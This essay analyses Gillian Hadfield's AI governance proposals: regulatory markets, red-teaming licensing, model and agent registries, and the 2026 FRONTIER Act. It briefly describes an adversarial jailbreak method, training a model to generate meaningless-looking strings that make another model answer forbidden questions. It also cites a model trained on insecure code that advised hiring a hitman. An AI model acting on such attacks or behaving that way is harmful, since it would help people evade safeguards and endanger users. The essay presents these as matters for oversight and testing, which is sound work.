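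Their own solution divides the work between the government and private regulators. The government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, work out how to achieve these outcomes. One might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving. The government licenses and audits these regulators, and requires every company in the field to buy the services of one. Companies choose their regulator and can switch.

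The government sets how well private regulators must protect the public, and a regulator that falls below that level can lose its licence. If the system works, a regulator can win customers only by finding a cheaper or less disruptive way to reach the same result.

### One company's path through the system

Hadfield and Clark worked out an example about biological weapons. Suppose a company is developing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the government wants to be sure the model won't help terrorists make a toxin.

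The government first announces a date by which every such developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" firm, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. It also appoints experts to issue the licences. A firm gets one if it can provide "high confidence" that the best known attacks on a model would not make it easier for such people to produce certain toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" means and can tighten that standard as they learn more.

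The company compares the licensed firms' prices and methods, signs with one and gives it access to the model. The firm looks for ways around the safeguards. It might train another model to produce strings of apparently meaningless characters that make the first model answer forbidden questions. If an attack works, the firm can require the company to fix the weakness, and can fine it if the government has granted that power.

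Meanwhile the experts keep checking the regulatory firm. If its methods turn out to be poor, they can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. A company whose regulator loses its licence must find another regulator. Clark and Hadfield suggested requiring regulators to hand over their tests and results when a customer leaves, so that switching is easy.

The same firm could work in several countries. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Some inspect the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, like juries. One country accepts all seven, another doesn't trust the panels, and a third doesn't trust the inspections of training data. A company that hires a regulator that runs statistical tests can sell in all three countries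 without them having to agree on a common standard. This is attractive because attempts to agree on common rules often fail. An effort to harmonise the regulation of medical devices began in 1992 and broke up about two decades later without success.

### Would the regulators do their job?

A regulator that depends on its customers' fees has a reason to please them, and credit rating agencies are a clear example of this risk. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and American financial rules made those ratings necessary for many sales. In 2008, entire classes of securities fell from the top rating to junk almost overnight.

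Clark and Hadfield blamed a lack of supervision. The US government had shielded the credit rating agencies from lawsuits over bad ratings, and a 2006 law barred the securities regulator from interfering with their methods. Two agencies also dominated the market. In a regulatory market, the government would supervise the private regulators directly and could limit each one's market share. It would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and the regulators would have a reason to expose rivals who cheated.

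Clark and Hadfield drew a different lesson from the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification, and reporters later found that managers had discouraged staff from raising problems. The government did little to check such arrangements. One inspector who oversaw nearly 400 people at manufacturers reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year. They argued that an independent firm would at least not take orders from the manufacturer's managers.

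That is a good answer to the Boeing case, but it doesn't deal with the rating agencies, which were already separate companies. They depended on issuers for money, as private AI regulators would depend on AI companies. So the proposal relies heavily on the government's willingness to punish a bad regulator.

The same is true of the worry that regulators will compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark reply that the licence sets a minimum, but a minimum matters only if the threat to revoke a licence is believable. Financial rules had come to rely so much on the big rating agencies that nobody could easily withdraw their approval. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's won back business by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

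Frontier AI could have this problem too. Hadfield and Clark concede that if only two or three companies build a type of system, they may not support enough regulators for real competition. With only two regulators, revoking one licence would leave a monopoly. They propose caps on market share, easy switching and a global market that gives each regulator more potential customers, but none of these increases the number of frontier developers.

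Having many regulators isn't enough either. England and Wales have nine approved regulators of legal services under a 2007 law, but each is tied to a profession. A solicitor can't move to the barristers' regulator without retraining, so the regulators hardly compete and have barely changed how they regulate.

Medical devices are a more hopeful case. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by a private organisation, and government staff audit the auditors. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth is good evidence that companies will use a shared private auditor, but it does little to show whether the devices became safer.

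How regulators are paid also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which the government pays private regulators for each company they oversee. A careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one never does. AI companies can see which kind they face, and many learn to behave safely only under a careful regulator.

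The government could pay a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Or it could use what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, where it always pays 1.2 but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The regulators' profits per company then look like this:

| Payment and company behaviour | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty; companies are safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 |
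| Vigilant; companies are safe only under a careful regulator | 0.2 | 0 |
| Vigilant; companies are always safe | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Bounties fail because a careful regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and earns nothing from the good tests it paid for. The vigilant incentive rewards the regulator for that deterrence, as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost of being careful. The last row shows a remaining weakness. If companies behave safely whatever the regulator does, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one, so regulators become lax and unsafe companies can return.

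Companies in this model don't choose among regulators, so it can't be used to test whether they would pick the most lenient one. The vigilant incentive also works only if the government finds out about unsafe companies that the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own.

That leads to what I think is the hardest problem for the proposal.

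If governments know too little about AI to regulate it, they may also know too little to judge the regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept much of this. Governments would still have to recruit technical experts and pay for serious oversight, though perhaps less than if they did all the regulating themselves. Officials could also compare the data and methods of several regulators in the same market. But Hadfield and Clark say the scheme can't work if a government is unwilling to regulate the regulators.

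How much expertise a government needs depends on what it is trying to measure. It can count car accidents and see whether one regulator's customers have more of them. But biological attacks are so rare that a good regulator and a bad one could both have a perfect record for years. In the red-teaming example, the experts would therefore have to judge the firms' methods, which takes much the same knowledge as testing the models.

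A government with enough such experts could test the models itself. Britain set up a public institute in 2023 to evaluate AI systems. The case for a market then depends on whether private regulators would invent better tests than public employees, and invent them faster. Hadfield and Clark are confident they would, because investors can fund many approaches at once and engineers can profit from the ones that work. Bova and colleagues' model partly supports this, since private regulators in it were better than direct government regulation at reducing risk without overregulating. But the government in the model could tell when the private regulators had failed.

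## What has she done since moving to Johns Hopkins?

In June 2024, Hadfield announced that she would join Johns Hopkins on 1 July, in both its new School of Government and Policy in Washington and the university's computer science department (Hadfield, 2024). The university announced her Bloomberg Distinguished Professorship in June 2025, almost a year after she started. Short biographies often merge her start date with the date of the professorship announcement.

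Her Normativity Lab there studies how AI systems can learn human norms, and its work includes the recent experiments on whether language models can discover a group's hidden rules. In 2026 she, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal researcher Nick Caputo ran a three-week programme in Washington for "AGI Governance Fellows". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

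Outside the university, Hadfield chairs the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with each other. She is also a part-time visiting researcher in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence group. She advises Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs). These would be licensed private bodies that check AI companies or their systems against publicly set goals. A version of that idea reached Congress in June 2026.

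### A registry of frontier models

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) sets out what she thinks governments need before they can regulate AI well. She wrote it for *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. By mid-2025, when she was writing it, American state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. Most of the debate was about which rules companies should follow, but Hadfield was more interested in the institutions that would write and enforce those rules.

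She disagrees with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". They expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, which would give existing institutions time to adapt. Hadfield thinks ordinary legal methods will fail if AI develops as its builders expect. AI agents would then make many economic decisions that people and companies make now, and the law does not yet recognise such agents. Regulators would also lack the public science they rely on elsewhere, such as established methods for drug trials.

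Her proposals depend less on this disagreement than she suggests. Governments already register cars, pesticides and medical devices, which are normal technologies, so someone who expects slow change could also accept a registry of AI models.

Regulators can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it, but frontier models are harder to examine because companies keep their methods secret and universities cannot afford to build their own. Even the developers cannot predict how a model will behave. In one experiment that Hadfield cites, researchers trained a model on insecure code, and it began advising people who were unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman.

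In July 2023 Hadfield, the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for AI models. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before selling them in the country. They would tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, where the data came from, what safety tests they had run and what they knew about each model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential, and models would not have to pass any test. The proposal set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that point. It did not claim that models became dangerous there.

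Businesses would also have to check that a model was registered before paying for it, just as employers have to check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. Developers would then register to avoid losing customers. This would also work on foreign developers, whom the government might struggle to punish directly.

The buyer's duty also lets officials use the registry to shut off a model. Suppose a bank's software checks the registry each time it uses a model. Another developer then reports that its own model can help amateurs make a nerve agent. Officials suspend the model the bank uses until somebody has tested it for the same ability. The next check fails, and the bank has to stop using the model or risk a penalty.

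A criminal would ignore the suspension, and officials might hesitate to order one that would disrupt thousands of businesses at once. Models that anyone can download are another difficulty, since a copy keeps running regardless of the model's registration status. Hadfield left open whether a business that runs such a model for its own purposes should have to check the registry. She thought the question could wait because downloadable models were much smaller than GPT-4, but it can't wait any longer, since the best ones now outperform the original GPT-4.

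### Who answers for an AI agent?

An AI agent takes a general instruction, makes a plan and acts on it, for example by sending emails or signing contracts. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To pass, it would probably have to order goods, rent warehouse space, set prices and perhaps hire people.

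Hadfield wants a public register of AI agents, like the ones states keep for companies. In an article for AI Frontiers, she called for standards such as an "Agent ID" that would make agents accountable to the legal and financial systems. If a company orders 5,000 kettles and never pays, a supplier who wants to sue can look it up in a state register and find the name and address of someone authorised to receive legal papers, but if an AI agent placed the order, the supplier might know only an email address.

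The information the register needs depends on whom the law holds responsible. If the user or the developer is liable for an agent's actions, the entry needs to link the agent to that person or company. Legislators could instead let agents own property, make contracts and be sued in their own names, as companies can. The register would then also have to record each agent's assets, and the agent would need money or insurance to pay its debts. Hadfield sees a reasonable chance that the law will develop this way. Tracing every deal back to a person is expensive, and it may seem unfair to blame users for acts they could not have foreseen.

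This second option would give users an incentive to gamble. Someone could give an agent $1,000, let it promise suppliers $1 million, keep the profits if the business succeeded and lose only $1,000 if it failed. Company law has long had the same problem. Hadfield would require assets or insurance, which would remedy the problem only if legislators set the amounts high enough.

Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check that it was registered, so the government could stop a misbehaving agent from doing business by revoking its registration. But this works only if suppliers know when a customer is an agent, and an unregistered agent could pose as a human buyer. Hadfield says some people are exploring private identification schemes. She thinks these cannot replace a public register, because a private scheme binds only its members and would not help an outsider harmed by an agent.

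### From Fathom's proposal to a federal bill

The *PNAS* article also argues again for regulatory markets, this time comparing them to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It is good evidence that a government can supervise a private regulator on a large scale. But brokers cannot switch to a rival regulator, so the comparison doesn't support Hadfield's main claim that competition would produce better ways to regulate.

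Fathom has promoted a milder scheme, which it described in *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate* in mid-2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. A state or the federal government would set safety goals and license IVOs, which would work out technical criteria for meeting the goals. AI companies could then voluntarily apply for a certificate, and a state could encourage them to do so by giving certified companies some protection from lawsuits.

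A careless company could therefore avoid checks by not applying. The protection from lawsuits would attract more companies, but it might prevent people harmed by AI from suing. If a certified chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself, his family might lose a claim that they could have brought against an uncertified company, even if the IVO had tested the chatbot badly.

Hadfield wrote in June 2026 that the idea was advancing through bills, studies and pilots "from California to Connecticut". An unsigned handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, describes Fathom's scheme in very similar words. Some of the progress was modest. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed IVOs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the version that passed in 2026 only requires a state commission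 to study them. Illinois's SB 315, now law, requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors but does not create a licensing system for them.

On 4 June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Section 112 would require every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an IVO and show it whatever records it needed, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The IVO would check whether the developer was following its published safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI systems, would license the IVOs. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the checks would take place every six months and that CAISI could order extra ones after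 a serious incident.

The draft was meant to gather comments. On 23 July its sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed that the House had referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no action since. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. By early December 2026 there was still no report of a vote on the FRONTIER Act, and neither it nor the earlier draft was law. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a senior executive at OpenAI, which the bill would regulate, had endorsed the bill's independent audits.

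### How close are the proposals to a regulatory market?

Both federal proposals have the basic parts of Hadfield's regulatory market, though the details differ. In both, the government sets a goal and licenses private bodies, and companies have to hire one of them.

| | Regulatory market | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The government, as a number or a principle | The government, mainly through CAISI | Congress defines acceptable risk; a Commerce Department official adds rules |
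| Who must buy? | Every company in the regulated field | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What does the private body decide? | Its methods and what its customers must do | Its methods, and whether a developer follows its own safety plan and the plan is adequate | Its methods, and whether a developer's safety plan and practices are adequate |

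The last row shows the largest difference. In a regulatory market, a private regulator turns the government's goal into requirements that its customers must meet. Under both federal proposals, the developer writes its own safety plan and the IVO judges it, so an IVO is closer to an auditor than to a regulator. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could narrow this difference, because it requires an applicant for an IVO licence to explain how it would prescribe corrections and requires the Commerce Department to write rules about when corrections become compulsory.

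The bill's standard is also hard to apply. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring $40 billion in benefits and might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. With a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but with a 5% chance, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. Nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance of something that has never happened. A more useful model could also impose more risk, since one with $60 billion in benefits would pass even at 5%.

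This is a problem for the part of the bill closest to Hadfield's idea. The Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had warned the developer and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer ignored it. That would give IVOs a strong reason to be careful, provided officials could recognise a failure before it became a disaster.

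The FRONTIER Act would also create very few customers for IVOs. Only companies in the top tier would have to hire one, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill, estimates that there are roughly five of them. Hadfield and Clark had already conceded that a handful of developers might not support enough regulators for real competition.

### Her case for the draft and its critics

Hadfield argued for the Great American AI Act in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner on 19 June 2026. A week earlier, the US government, citing national security, had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, its most capable public model. Anthropic disputed that the model was dangerous. Hadfield did not take a side but pointed out that there was no neutral way to settle the question.

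She thought the new laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers publish safety plans, still left companies "grading their own homework". Her objection to the government giving CAISI more money to test the models itself was that good enough tests do not exist yet. A few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the best independent work, and they depend on the access AI companies grant them. As in her work with Clark, she expects a market to produce better tests.

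In the same piece, she said that she and her "colleagues at Fathom" had developed the IVO model "a decade ago". This is roughly right for the general idea, since she published *Rules for a Flat World* in 2017 and must have worked on it earlier. But she and Clark first applied it to AI in their December 2019 preprint, and in mid-2025 Fathom itself described the idea as "relatively new to the AI policy conversation". Her author line named only Johns Hopkins, so the phrase "colleagues at Fathom" was the only sign of her connection to a group campaigning for IVOs. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations.

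She also described verification as a "crash test" of the products themselves, not an audit of whether a company had kept its word. Under Section 112, however, IVOs would audit whether developers keep to their plans, as well as judge the plans and procedures. IVOs might test models to do this, but the summary of the draft includes no requirement that they do. The FRONTIER Act is a little closer to her description because it assigns compliance audits to a separate outside firm.

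A more important disagreement is about what happens when an IVO finds a serious problem. Hadfield wrote that if an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found the draft much less clear on this point. CAISI could penalise a developer for refusing to hire an IVO or show it records, but a developer that complied might be free to ignore the IVO's advice. Bullock, who researches AI law, still called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far. He opposed passing it as written mainly because it would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

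The FRONTIER Act partly addresses his criticism of enforcement. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an IVO that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time after a full one. This power resembles the off switch in Hadfield's registry, but the government would act directly on the developer rather than through its customers. The bill also includes a registry, but it records developers' names, owners and addresses rather than what their models can do.

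Fathom welcomed the bill but asked Congress to give the government more ways to make companies fix weak safeguards early. These can be dangerous long before a catastrophe is imminent. Because Fathom supports the bill, its criticism carries some weight.

Other critics doubt that IVOs would be independent. Germer (2026) argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act lacks "truly independent verification" and does not require records to be made as events happen. Developers would choose and pay the IVOs that judge them. Bullock predicted that auditors under the similar arrangement in Illinois would compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thought federal rules on licences and conflicts of interest could prevent this, and the FRONTIER Act requires such rules.

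Section 112 of the earlier draft would make the problem worse in one respect, because it protects IVOs from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited. Hadfield and Clark had listed a similar protection among the reasons credit rating agencies gave bad ratings before 2008. One argument for the protection is that a small testing firm could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might find no insurer willing to cover one. But an IVO that cannot be sued for such losses has less reason to be careful, so the scheme has to rely more on the threat of revoking its licence.

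That threat requires a capable government office. The draft would have let Congress give CAISI $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The FRONTIER Act instead gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write the rules for safety plans and for licensing IVOs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the official's many duties and argues that the bill does little to set up an office to carry them out. This is a serious weakness because a regulatory market, by Hadfield's account, depends on such oversight.
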